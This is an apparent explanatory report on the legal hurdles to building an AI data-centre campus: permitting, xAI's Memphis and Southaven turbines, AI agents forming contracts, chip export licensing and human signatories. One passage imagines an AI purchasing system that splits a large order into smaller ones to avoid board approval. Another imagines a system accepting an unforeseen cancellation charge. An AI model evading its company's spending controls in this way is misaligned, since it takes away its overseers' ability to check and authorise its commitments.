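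The order directed agencies to find more categories of work that need no detailed NEPA review. It also directed them to presume that a federal loan or grant does not trigger such a review if it covers less than half of a project's cost. The Departments of the Interior, Energy and Defense were to offer suitable land.

The next day, the Energy Department named four of its sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, for AI data centres. In September 2025 EPA said it would let developers start building the parts of a site that emit nothing, such as concrete pads, before they had air permits. In January 2026 the Army Corps of Engineers listed data centres among the developments that can use its general permit for commercial building, which covers the loss of up to half an acre of protected water.

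For the Texas campus, the EPA change is probably the most useful. A private site with no protected wetlands and no federal money doesn't need a NEPA review, so faster reviews would not save time. The order also can't change a city's zoning or speed up a state's air permit. A developer that moved to federal land would avoid the council but would need approval from the federal agency that owns the land, which usually requires a NEPA review.

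### xAI builds first

xAI has gone much further than pouring concrete before its permits arrived. The company, which SpaceX bought in February 2026 and now calls SpaceXAI, trains its chatbot Grok in and around Memphis, Tennessee. It says it built its first data centre there, Colossus, in 122 days in 2024 and took another 92 to double it to 200,000 processors. More than 30 temporary gas turbines helped to power the site before the county issued a permit for 15 permanent ones in July 2025.

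The second data centre, Colossus 2, is also in Memphis, but its main power plant is just across the state line in Southaven. Gaffney explains in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* that xAI brought in turbines on trailers because the grid could not deliver enough electricity in time. It started with 18 in the summer of 2025, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). By July 2026 state regulators counted 69, with a capacity of about 1,775 megawatts, or about 1.75 times what the example campus needs at full load. xAI installed this capacity in about a year without an air permit.

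In July 2025 the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality told xAI that its gas turbines needed no permit because they were mobile and would each stay for less than 12 months. In March 2026 the state approved 41 permanent turbines with a capacity of 1.2 gigawatts. E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines* reported that about 20 turbines were already running at the time. When the number of mobile turbines reached 46 in May, the department said that xAI did not have to report new ones, according to Our Tupelo.

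The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, which lets private citizens enforce pollution law when regulators do not. Its complaint covered 27 turbines with a capacity of at least 495 megawatts. Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP, says in *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* that the turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year, half a mile from the nearest homes. Their actual emissions may have been much lower.

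In June the Justice Department sided with xAI and asked the court to dismiss the case, submitting a declaration from the Defense Department's chief AI officer that Grok's continued operation was a matter of "paramount national security". Judge Debra Brown refused on 19 October, ruling that the government could block a citizen's suit only by bringing its own case and pursuing it diligently, which EPA had not done. Four days later the Justice Department filed a claim against the NAACP in the same lawsuit, asking Brown to declare that it had the power to end the case. *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026) describes both filings.

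On 30 October Brown rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss, ruling that the plant was not a mobile source and so not exempt from air permits on that ground (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). She found that the state had "fairly notified" xAI of its view, but that the court did not have to agree with it. The ruling lets the case continue and imposes no penalty. The NAACP has also asked for a preliminary injunction, which would apply before the final judgment.

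The state has not changed its position, and told reporters that the ruling did not bind it because it was not a party to the case. On 10 November its permit board upheld the permit for the 41 permanent turbines after a two-day hearing (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*). The NAACP had argued that the permit should have required xAI to pay for emission cuts elsewhere, because the Memphis area already fails federal smog standards.

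xAI has agreed with the state to remove all 69 temporary turbines by 2027, according to Nguyen (2026), in *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*. If it does, a final judgment may well arrive after the turbines have gone.

The company also started building without the stormwater permits that a corporate officer has to apply for. Inspectors visited in July 2026 and confirmed that work had affected about 30 acres. One site's last permit had expired in 2023. The maximum penalty is $25,000 a day, and xAI told investors that the total could reach $6.1 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceXAI Started Southaven Data Center Construction Without Water Permits, Mississippi Alleges* (2026). That would add about 0.03 per cent to the $20 billion cost of the data centre planned there.

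The air case could cost much more. The NAACP is asking for up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as one violation a day and imposed the maximum, a year of operation would cost about $1.2 billion. But Gaffney cites an estimate by Cleanview that an AI data centre can bring in $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, so 495 megawatts would bring in $5 billion to $6 billion a year. Profit would be lower than revenue, and courts seldom impose the maximum, but on these figures a developer could expect to come out ahead by running the turbines first and paying the penalties later. An injunction that shut down the turbines would be a stronger deterrent, because it would stop the revenue.

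## Buying chips and equipment: can an AI bind a company?

The stricter of ERCOT's two sworn forms requires the campus developer to have ordered everything that takes 18 months or more to arrive. Large transformers, which lower the grid's high voltage to a level the campus can use, usually take that long, and factories build them to order. Suppose the example campus needs ten, at an illustrative price of $4 million each.

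### From quotation to contract

An engineer writes a specification for the transformers, covering voltage, capacity, cooling and how much energy they may waste. A buyer in the purchasing department sends it to several makers. Each maker's sales staff reply with a quotation giving a price, a delivery date and how long the price holds. In law, a quotation is usually only an invitation to deal. The buyer makes the offer by sending a purchase order, and the maker accepts by confirming it.

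Before the order goes out, the developer's buyer compares the bids and negotiates. Because factories are booked far ahead, the delivery date and the cancellation charge may matter more than the price. The buyer then asks someone at the company with a high enough spending limit to approve the order. Meanwhile, the maker checks the developer's credit and asks for a deposit. An officer signs for each company, the developer pays the deposit, and the maker reserves factory time.

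A person acts at each of these points today, but software could do most of the work. Some companies have already automated the bargaining. Walmart Canada tested a negotiating chatbot on 89 suppliers, and it reached agreement with 64 per cent of them, Remko Van Hoek and colleagues reported in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2022. The purchases were routine, and Walmart had decided in advance which terms the chatbot could trade.

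However, a buyer cannot list every preference in advance. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare this to the difficulty of writing a contract that covers every eventuality. A developer might tell an AI system to get the transformers as early as possible for no more than $40 million. The system could accept an 80 per cent cancellation charge to get an earlier delivery date, because nobody had thought to forbid it.

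### How software forms a contract

American law dealt with ordering by computer long before language models existed. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which drafts model statutes for the states, completed the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* in 1999, when large manufacturers were already exchanging orders electronically. According to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted the act.

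The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that can start or respond to a transaction without a person reviewing it. Under section 14, the main rule, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms (quoted from Minnesota's version, which the Revisor of Statutes publishes as *Automated Transactions*). An electronic agent can also form a contract with a human.

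The drafters' comments give the example of a carmaker whose computer orders parts when stocks run low. If the supplier's computer confirms the order and starts the shipment, the two companies have a contract that nobody has read. Section 9 attributes the order to the carmaker because the computer is the carmaker's tool. If the computer puts the carmaker's name on the order, that can also count as the carmaker's signature.

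Section 101(h) of the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 contains a similar rule, which also covers New York. A court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the law attributes the agent's action to the party being bound.

Neither statute requires a human to read the transformer order. They remove only one objection to the contract, and ordinary contract law still decides whether the parties agreed and on what terms. The state act applies only when both sides have agreed to deal electronically, so a transformer maker can insist on paper and a meeting. The act also excludes letters of credit, which the developer may need for a deposit or a power contract and which fall under separate rules.

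An electronic agent, like an AI agent, is not an agent in the legal sense. It is closer to a fax machine, except that it can initiate communication. The 1999 drafters assumed that software would stay within its programming, but they foresaw that AI might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically". They left it to the courts to adapt the definition if that happened.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a model law on automated contracting in July 2024 and published it with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). The model law explicitly covers "non-deterministic" systems, which may respond differently to the same input, as language models often do. Under Article 5, a contract is not invalid solely because no natural person reviewed it. Article 7 lets the parties agree on how to attribute a system's actions. If they have not, the actions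 are attributed to the person who used the system to carry them out, even if the result was unexpected.

A model law has no force until a country enacts it. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes another, for Commonwealth countries, meant to make UNCITRAL's newer texts easier to adopt. For a purchase in Texas, the UNCITRAL text matters mainly as evidence that lawyers from many countries have agreed on the basic position the American drafters took 25 years earlier, that the software is a tool and its user bears the consequences.

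### Whose intention counts

Whether a contract is binding sometimes depends on what a party knew. For example, if a seller knows that a buyer has misread the price, a court may set the contract aside. When software sets the price, the court has to decide whose knowledge to examine.

The leading case is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in February 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with its own software. B2C2's programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for when the software could not get enough market data. The normal rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In April 2017, a fault in Quoine's systems left the exchange with very few orders. Quoine's platform then automatically bought ether for customers who had traded with borrowed money, and the only offers left were from B2C2's software at the fallback price. B2C2 sold about 309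 ether, worth some 12 bitcoin, for 3,092 bitcoin.

Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that its customers had made a mistake about the price and that B2C2 must have known. The court held, by four to one, that the relevant knowledge was what the programmer knew from writing the program until the trades. The programmer had not set the price to exploit anyone's mistake, so the contracts stood and Quoine had broken its agreement by cancelling them.

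The majority's test works for B2C2's software because a human had chosen the price of 10 and could explain why. A language model that negotiates to buy electrical transformers has no such programmer. The company that trained it knows nothing about the campus, and the employee who gave it instructions may not have foreseen any of the terms. A judge could instead look at the employee's instructions, the system's records of its own reasoning, or both.

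Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. Such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. This test is probably easier to apply to a language model because it does not require a programmer who knew the price, but it gives companies less certainty that completed trades will stand.

UNCITRAL considered adding a rule on state of mind. One suggestion was to infer it from how someone had designed the system and the circumstances in which they used it. The drafters left the matter to judges because national laws differ so much. That was reasonable, but it means a company using AI to negotiate cannot yet know which of its internal records a court would treat as its intention.

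### How a supplier knows the order is authorised

A supplier that doubts a vice-president's authority can ask for a board resolution, or for a certificate from the company secretary that lists who may sign. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a company that has led a supplier to believe that a manager has authority may have to honour the manager's contract, even if the manager broke an internal spending limit. The doctrine does not protect a supplier that knew about the limit.

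It is less clear how these rules apply to software. If the law treats an AI system as merely a tool, the company may struggle to argue that the tool exceeded its authority, so an order far above the limit might bind the company more firmly than the same order from an employee. A court could instead apply the rules on employees by analogy. UNCITRAL's guide says its attribution rule should not displace the law of agency, but it does not explain how to combine the two.

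A digital signature or login can show that an order came from the developer's system, but not that anyone at the company had the right to let the system spend $40 million. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Law at the Speed of AI* about current technical standards for AI agents, which can confirm that an agent had permission to use a system but not that it had legal authority to act. They propose a public registry that would link each agent to a legal person.

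Two companies that trade regularly can use a simpler arrangement, a framework agreement under which any order from a certain account, up to a certain amount, counts as the buyer's order. Manufacturers have used such agreements for electronic ordering since before the 1999 act. Officers sign the framework once, and the software can then place hundreds of orders under it.

Suppliers can also use their terms to restrict who deals with them. Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service* forbid anyone to accept them for a school without the necessary authority. In another set of terms, Anthropic bars automated access to its services unless the customer uses an API key (a credential issued for software) or has explicit permission. A company can rewrite these contract terms whenever it likes.

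### What happens after a mistake

Suppose the AI system orders 100 transformers instead of ten, for $400 million. The 1999 act protects an individual who makes an error while dealing with another party's machine. The campus developer cannot use that protection, because its own machine made the error. It has to rely on the general law of mistake, which in most states could release it from the contract if the transformer maker had reason to know that the order was wrong. A maker that had seen plans for a 1-gigawatt campus would have good reason to suspect an order for ten times as many transformers as the campus needed.

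Article 8 of the UNCITRAL model law, which countries can leave out, would have a similar effect. The maker could not rely on the order if the developer could not reasonably have expected it and the maker knew, or should have known, that the developer did not expect it.

The 80 per cent cancellation charge is a harder problem for the developer. The number of transformers is right, and the charge, though high, looks like something a buyer would accept in return for early delivery. The maker has no reason to suspect a mistake, so the contract is probably binding. The developer could try to recover its loss from the company that supplied the AI system, but software contracts usually limit such claims.

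Anthropic raised these uncertainties in its prospectus when it prepared to go public in 2026. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that the prospectus described it as unsettled whether, and when, an agent's action can legally bind the person or organisation that deployed it. Anthropic also warned that the limits on liability in its own contracts might not be "enforceable or adequate". *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the version Anthropic published on 26 October had 93 pages of risk factors.

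Shareholders can sue a company that fails to disclose a risk, so its lawyers have good reason to list even remote ones. The warning is therefore weak evidence that courts would refuse to enforce an ordinary purchase order. The statutes are fairly clear on that question, and the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* says there is no serious dispute that the law attributes an agent's acts to its owner. The law is less certain about acts that the owner neither asked for nor expected. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, suggested in September 2026 that developers or users would be liable for what they instruct agents to do. Free Press Journal reports that he also asked whether an innocent user should be held responsible for an unforeseen result.

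Most court rulings on AI agents have concerned questions other than whether an AI can bind a company. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made the airline compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about discounted fares. It rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The ruling is consistent with treating software as a tool, but it rested on negligence, not contract. In *Mobley v Workday*, a California court let job applicants pursue a claim that Workday itself, rather than the screening software it sells, was an agent of the employers.

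In March 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco ordered Perplexity to stop its Comet browser, which can shop for its user, from entering customers' password-protected Amazon accounts. The judge found that Amazon would probably be able to show that Comet had done so with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. An appeals court soon put the order on hold. If the judge's reasoning is upheld, a buyer's authorisation will not be enough for an AI system to use a supplier's website when the supplier objects.

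### What limits a large purchase in practice

Companies control spending through a delegation of authority, an internal document that sets how much each role can commit. In a typical arrangement, a buyer might approve orders up to $50,000, the head of purchasing up to $1 million and the chief financial officer up to $25 million. The board would decide on anything larger, such as a $40 million transformer order.

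No general law sets those amounts. In Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, directors must be natural persons and the company operates under their direction, but they can delegate most purchasing decisions. (Limited liability companies have looser rules, covered in the discussion of AI-managed legal entities.) Federal securities law requires listed companies to ensure that transactions follow management's "general or specific authorization". A general authorisation can cover many purchases, so the law does not require a manager to approve each one.

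| Limit on the purchase | Where it comes from | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Human directors oversee the company | State corporate law | A new statute |
| The board approves orders above a set amount | The company's own policy | A board vote |
| A sale of goods for $500 or more needs a signed record | State commercial law | Nothing, but an electronic signature meets it |
| A bank identifies a new corporate customer and the people behind it | Federal banking rules | A new rule |
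| The seller refuses customers under sanctions | Federal sanctions law | A new law, though software can do the checks |
| The supplier checks credit and asks for a deposit | The supplier's policy | The supplier's decision |
| A named officer signs the order | Usually the supplier's or lender's policy | The supplier's or lender's decision |

The legal requirements in the table apply mainly to setting up the company and its bank account, which a person can do before the AI system buys anything. The obstacles to a particular order are mostly habits, which can change quickly but exist for good reasons.

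Suppose the transformer maker takes a 20 per cent deposit, or $8 million, and spends $25 million on materials and labour before the developer abandons the order. If the maker can sell the unfinished transformers for $10 million, it loses $7 million. It can sue, but the developer might argue that its software placed the order by mistake. An officer's signature makes that argument much less plausible and takes only a few minutes to obtain. The maker also wants someone to call if the design changes or a payment is late.

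Delegated limits also protect the buyer, but they need adapting for software. An employee who split a $40 million order into 40 smaller ones to avoid board approval would know this was against the rules, whereas an AI system might do it because smaller orders go through faster. A sensible authorisation would therefore limit total spending per supplier and per month, as well as the size of each order.

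### Which purchases an AI could complete now

Suppose the developer's board passes a resolution allowing an AI system to buy anything on the construction schedule, within set limits and from suppliers a person has approved. The system has a company account, and its orders carry the company's name. Under the 1999 act, an ordinary purchase of goods needs no further human review.

The system could buy cables, pumps, server racks and other standard goods straight away, since many suppliers already take such orders online. If the developer pays in advance, the supplier has little reason to care who or what chose the goods. Under a framework agreement, the system could probably place individual orders worth several million dollars for goods that the supplier could easily resell.

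Suppliers would start refusing at much lower amounts when a new customer wants credit. A supplier would probably ask such a customer for a human signature at around $1 million, and a regular supplier perhaps at $10 million, though these are rough guesses and would vary by industry. The supplier's potential loss matters more than the price. A maker might accept a $10 million order for standard generators, paid in full in advance, more readily than a $2 million order on credit for switchgear that fits only one building.

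The transformer order is above both amounts, and the goods are made to order. The maker would almost certainly ask for an officer's signature, and the developer's board would probably want to see the contract. Directors can approve it between meetings by written consent, so their approval might take a few days, while the transformers may take years to arrive.

Chips are harder for an AI system to buy. At an illustrative $40,000 each, the 50,000 processors for one building would cost $2 billion. Buyers usually borrow to make a purchase that large, and lenders want certificates from named officers and opinions from law firms before they release the money. When chips are scarce, the supplier also has to decide which customers to serve first, and its executives will want to discuss that with the customer's executives. An AI system could prepare both sides for that conversation, but neither company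 is likely to let it make the final decision on a $2 billion purchase yet.

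## Getting an export licence

If the developer wanted its $2 billion order of chips delivered to a building in Saudi Arabia instead of Texas, someone would first have to get an export licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports of commercial goods with military uses. BIS can refuse even a complete and accurate application.

### When chips and computing services need a licence

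Whether an AI chip needs an export licence depends on how powerful it is, where it is going, and where the company that will use it has its headquarters. An advanced chip needs a licence to go to Macau or to any country in Country Group D:5, a list of countries under a US arms embargo that includes China. It also needs one to go to some countries in other groups, including the Gulf states. Exports to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary need a licence even if the subsidiary is in a country where other buyers don't need one. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement, which dates from 2023, still covers foreign subsidiaries of companies from all D:5 countries and Macau, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

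*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries where chip shipments need a licence, because BIS thinks chips sent there are more likely than usual to end up somewhere else. American companies can still ship chips to their own sites in these countries without a licence if they meet reporting conditions.

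| What the developer does | Does it need a US export licence? |
|---|---|
| Buys chips in the US for the Texas campus and serves American customers | No |
| Brings in servers or transformers made abroad | No, since these are imports, though the country of origin may have its own export rules |
| Rents capacity in Texas to a French company | Generally no |
| Sends a faulty server abroad for repair | Possibly, depending on the chip and the country |
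| Shares controlled chip technology with a foreign engineer in Texas | Possibly, because the law treats this as an export |
| Ships chips to its own site in Malaysia | No, if its ultimate parent company is American and the exporter files the reports |
| Ships chips to its own site in Saudi Arabia | Yes |

An American campus rarely needs an export licence to serve foreign customers, because BIS has long held that renting out computing power is not an export. It took that position in 2009 and repeated it in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November rule narrows that position, but its new licence requirement applies only when someone exports chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country. A Texas developer that bought its chips in the United States has done none of these, so the rule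 does not seem to stop it from renting capacity to a Chinese company. A campus in Malaysia with the same chips would need a licence to do so above a certain size. Other rules, such as those against helping foreign military intelligence, could still forbid the Texas deal.

### What the applicant files and who reviews it

The applicant for a US export licence must be the exporter, meaning the person or company in the United States that controls the shipment. For a shipment to a new site in Saudi Arabia, the exporter might be the chip maker, the server maker or the developer. An agent can file the application with the exporter's written authority. A false statement in the application is illegal, and a wilful violation can carry up to 20 years in prison.

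In a licence application, the exporter describes the goods, the buyer and the intended use. Sensitive sales require much more. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse to license chips such as Nvidia's H200 for China, and began reviewing applications case by case. Under that rule, published in the Federal Register (2026), the exporter must certify that the sale will not take supply or factory capacity away from American buyers. Shipments of a given chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number the exporter ships to American customers. An independent laboratory must test every shipment, and the exporter must list any remote users from China, Russia and five other countries.

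Software could do much of this work. It could calculate a chip's performance and find its category in the regulations, compare the buyer with lists of restricted companies, trace the buyer's owners and draft the application. Checking the volume limit takes only simple arithmetic. The promise about factory capacity is harder because it concerns future production at factories the exporter may not own, and somebody at the company has to decide whether to make it.

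The Bureau of Industry and Security shares the application with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. Its *Procedures for processing license applications* set a limit of 90 calendar days, which equals the total time allowed for the stages of a case that is escalated to the President.

| Stage | Days allowed |
|---|---|
| BIS checks the application and refers it to the other agencies | 9 |
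| Each agency recommends approval or refusal | 30 |
| If they disagree, the chair of an operating committee decides | 14 |
| A dissenting agency may appeal | 5 |
| A more senior committee votes | 11 |
| A dissenting agency may appeal again | 5 |
| A review board chaired by the Commerce Secretary votes | 11 |
| A dissenting agency may appeal to the President | 5 |

If nobody objects, the application needs only the first two stages, which take at most 39 days. An agency that misses its 30-day deadline is treated as having no objection. No similar default applies to BIS, so an exporter whose application has passed the 90-day deadline still cannot ship.

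Only an official appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate, or someone properly acting in such a post, can make the first appeal, and the head of the agency must make any later ones. An AI system at the Defense Department might find the best argument against a sale, but it could not make the appeal.

BIS can pause the 90-day limit while it waits for the applicant to answer questions, checks the buyer abroad or seeks a promise from a foreign government. If an exporter takes 20 days to find an answer, the limit moves to day 110. An AI system with access to the company's records might find the same answer in an hour, which is probably the most useful thing it could do after the exporter has applied.

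### How long a decision takes

BIS took an average of 62 days to process an application in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, and processed nearly 20 per cent fewer applications, according to *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (Zheng, 2026). In 2023 it processed nearly 38,000 applications and approved 85 per cent of them, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026). Even applications to export chips to allies such as Canada and Japan took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to figures the semiconductor industry's trade association collected from its members.

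Exporters describe much longer waits. Zheng surveyed 31 companies for the US-China Business Council in July 2026. Two-thirds had applications that had been pending for at least three months, and 31 per cent had some that had been pending for one to two years. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by the Washington think tank CSIS, also had 31 responses, and 56 per cent reported average reviews of more than 180 days. CSIS warned that it could not verify the answers or separate sales to allies from sales to countries of concern.

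The official average and the surveys can both be right. Suppose BIS decides 90 of 100 applications in 50 days each and leaves the other ten undecided for two years. The official average would be 50 days, because the other ten would not count until BIS decided them. Companies with applications stuck at BIS are also more likely to answer a survey about delays. A developer with a routine application can therefore expect to wait about two months, while one with a politically sensitive application can't rely on any average.

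Part of the slowdown comes from a shortage of staff. In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) posted in July, senators told the head of BIS that the Commerce Department had lost roughly 20 per cent of its staff. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) also cites a long government shutdown. GAO, Congress's audit office, recommended that the department plan its workforce further ahead and give the other agencies all the relevant information. AI could help reduce these delays by summarising files and finding similar past cases for the remaining officers.

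It would help much less with an application that officials have read but do not want to decide. The senators cited reports that BIS was holding some routine applications indefinitely. The House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog* describes a bipartisan bill from April 2026 that would require decisions within 90 days and an audit of the review process. A firm deadline would end the waiting, but BIS could meet it by refusing the hard cases.

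### The arms exporter's empowered official

The State Department licenses arms exports under separate rules, which do not cover ordinary AI chips but are much stricter about who signs. An "empowered official" must sign the application. *Empowered Official* (2012), in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines this as a US person directly employed by the applicant or its subsidiary, in a position with authority over policy or management. The company must authorise the official in writing to sign, and the official must understand the export laws and the penalties for breaking them.

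The last and most unusual condition is that the official must have independent authority to look into any part of the proposed export and to check that it is legal and the information accurate. Under the current version, section 120.67 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), the official must also be able to refuse to sign "without prejudice or other adverse recourse", which means the company may not punish the refusal.

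An AI system could not qualify, because it is neither a US person nor an employee. These rules can count a company as a US person, but not the company's software. An employee who signs whatever an AI system recommends is a harder case.

Suppose a manufacturer's system prepares 500 applications a month and a qualified manager signs all of them. If the manager is told to sign everything the system approves, the manager lacks independent authority and does not meet the definition, whatever the company's letter of appointment says. The same is true if the company replaces managers who refuse to sign. But if the manager understands the law, can question any application and is free to reject it, the definition is probably met even if the manager has agreed with the system every time, because the rule requires the authority to inquire but does not specify how often the manager must use it.

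That leaves a gap between having the authority and exercising it. At 20 minutes each, 500 applications would take the manager 167 hours, about a month's full-time work. A manager who signed them all in an afternoon would still hold the right position, but would find it hard to convince an investigator that the authority was real. (The next part of the subject is people who sign without any such authority.)

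The chip rules have no equivalent of the arms rules' empowered official. A chip exporter needs someone with authority to file for the company, but the regulations do not protect that person's right to refuse. Extending the arms rule to chips would not affect how BIS decides on licences, but it would slow an automated exporter somewhat, because the company would have to employ enough officials to read what its software wrote.

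### The November 2026 rule on remote computing

Before November 2026, a Chinese AI developer that could not import Nvidia's best chips could rent them in a data centre abroad. A new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, another D:5 country or Macau. Systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts are exempt.

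Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. One building with 50,000 H100s would have about 66 times the threshold amount. BIS adds together data centres that share work over a network, so an operator can't avoid the rule by dividing the work among several sites.

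The requirement also applies after the sale. If a data centre in Malaysia bought its chips for local customers and later signed up a large Chinese customer, its owner or operator would need a licence for the change. Sellers therefore have to investigate their customers' customers, including who owns them. Software can search company registers much faster than a compliance officer, but it can't find unrecorded owners.

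Data centres that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence if they want to continue. BIS also has 90 days to decide an application, so an operator that applied on 19 November might not get an answer until 17 February, and BIS has often taken longer. The rule is already in force, though the public can comment on it until 19 January.

The rule has already changed at least one company's plans. In the week it was announced, Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people familiar with the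 matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

The forecast comes from unnamed sources and assumes a complete loss of access, which may not happen. Even if the gap between releases doubled, Moonshot's progress would not necessarily halve, because each release could be a bigger improvement than before. Still, an extra six months per model would be a long delay for a single legal step.

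The evidence from Z.AI, another Chinese developer, is less clear. Its next flagship model is late, and one source said the new rule could push the launch into 2027. But the same source partly blamed the delay on American companies' success in stopping distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers. In November Z.AI released a smaller model with a new design that it says performs as well as models about three or four times the size, so better designs may partly make up for the shortage of chips.

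### Refusals that no application can prevent

BIS reviews applications under the November rule case by case, so a licence is possible in principle. However, BIS says the restrictions are meant to undermine the ability of companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. A Chinese developer that wants the chips for training is therefore asking to do what BIS wrote the rule to prevent, and it can't solve that problem by supplying a missing document or adding security guards.

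The decision was political from the start. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that they had never seen a BIS rule written outside the bureau. John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule, saying the most advanced chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy".

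The other steps give a developer more ways forward. Texas has to grant an air permit to a plant that meets the standards, and a developer that loses a zoning vote can try the next county. The export rules follow American chips around the world, so moving the site often doesn't help. The courts offer less help too, because Congress exempted most export control decisions from the law under which judges normally review what agencies do. (Whether deliberate limits like these cap AI progress is a question for later.)

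Suppose an exporter spends three weeks preparing an application and BIS takes 62 days to decide. If AI cut the preparation to one day, the total would fall from 83 days to 63, or by about a quarter. If AI also helped BIS's staff, the total might fall much further. If the government intends to refuse the licence, faster processing would only bring the refusal sooner.

AI could also help a developer search for a country where its chips need no licence. But the November rule lets the Commerce Secretary add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, so chips that need no licence when the developer signs a lease there may need one by the time they are ready to ship.

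## Using people to sign for an AI

When an AI system writes a campus developer's stormwater application or picks its transformers, someone at the company still has to sign. Legally, that person acts for the company, not the software, because an AI system cannot be a principal, the party bound by what an agent does on its behalf.

Some officers who sign for an AI system read the document, question the people behind it and occasionally refuse, while others approve whatever the software sends them. An AI system can also hire a stranger as a proxy for a single act, such as photographing a site or collecting a package.

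The principal is harder to identify when the signer is a hired stranger. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a lawyer's commentary, says the principal for the stranger's contract could be the AI agent's developer, the company that holds the account, or the platform that arranged the job. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* suggests that a court could treat the customer as the principal and the company supplying the software as the agent. Even if the supplier exceeded its authority, the deal could bind a customer who approved it afterwards.

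### Ten thousand documents a month

In many American states, a lender must go to court to take a borrower's home. It can win without a trial by filing an affidavit, a written statement sworn by someone with personal knowledge of the loan. The affidavit replaces a witness whom the borrower's lawyer could cross-examine, so the court depends on the signatory having read it.

Jeffrey Stephan led the team that signed these documents at GMAC Mortgage. In *Deposition of Jeffrey Stephan* (2009), the transcript of his testimony in a Florida case, he estimated that his 13 staff brought him about 10,000 documents a month. That is roughly one a minute for a full-time worker. Outside lawyers wrote the documents. Stephan's staff checked which company he was signing for but did not compare the contents with GMAC's records. He signed in bulk and carried the papers to a notary, who had not watched him sign.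 When asked whether a notary who thought a document improper could raise it with anyone, Stephan said he didn't know.

He also signed as a vice-president of MERS, a company that registers mortgages for lenders. MERS neither paid nor trained him, and he had never visited its offices. A title like that alone would not qualify someone to sign the campus's stormwater application.

Homeowners' lawyers exposed this practice, which became known as robo-signing, by questioning the signatories under oath. In Maine, the mortgage company Fannie Mae had used one of Stephan's affidavits against a homeowner, Nicolle Bradbury. Stephan testified that he had checked only the calculation of what she owed. The trial court found that Fannie Mae had submitted the affidavit in bad faith, withdrew its earlier ruling against Bradbury and ordered the company to pay $23,779.36 of her legal costs.

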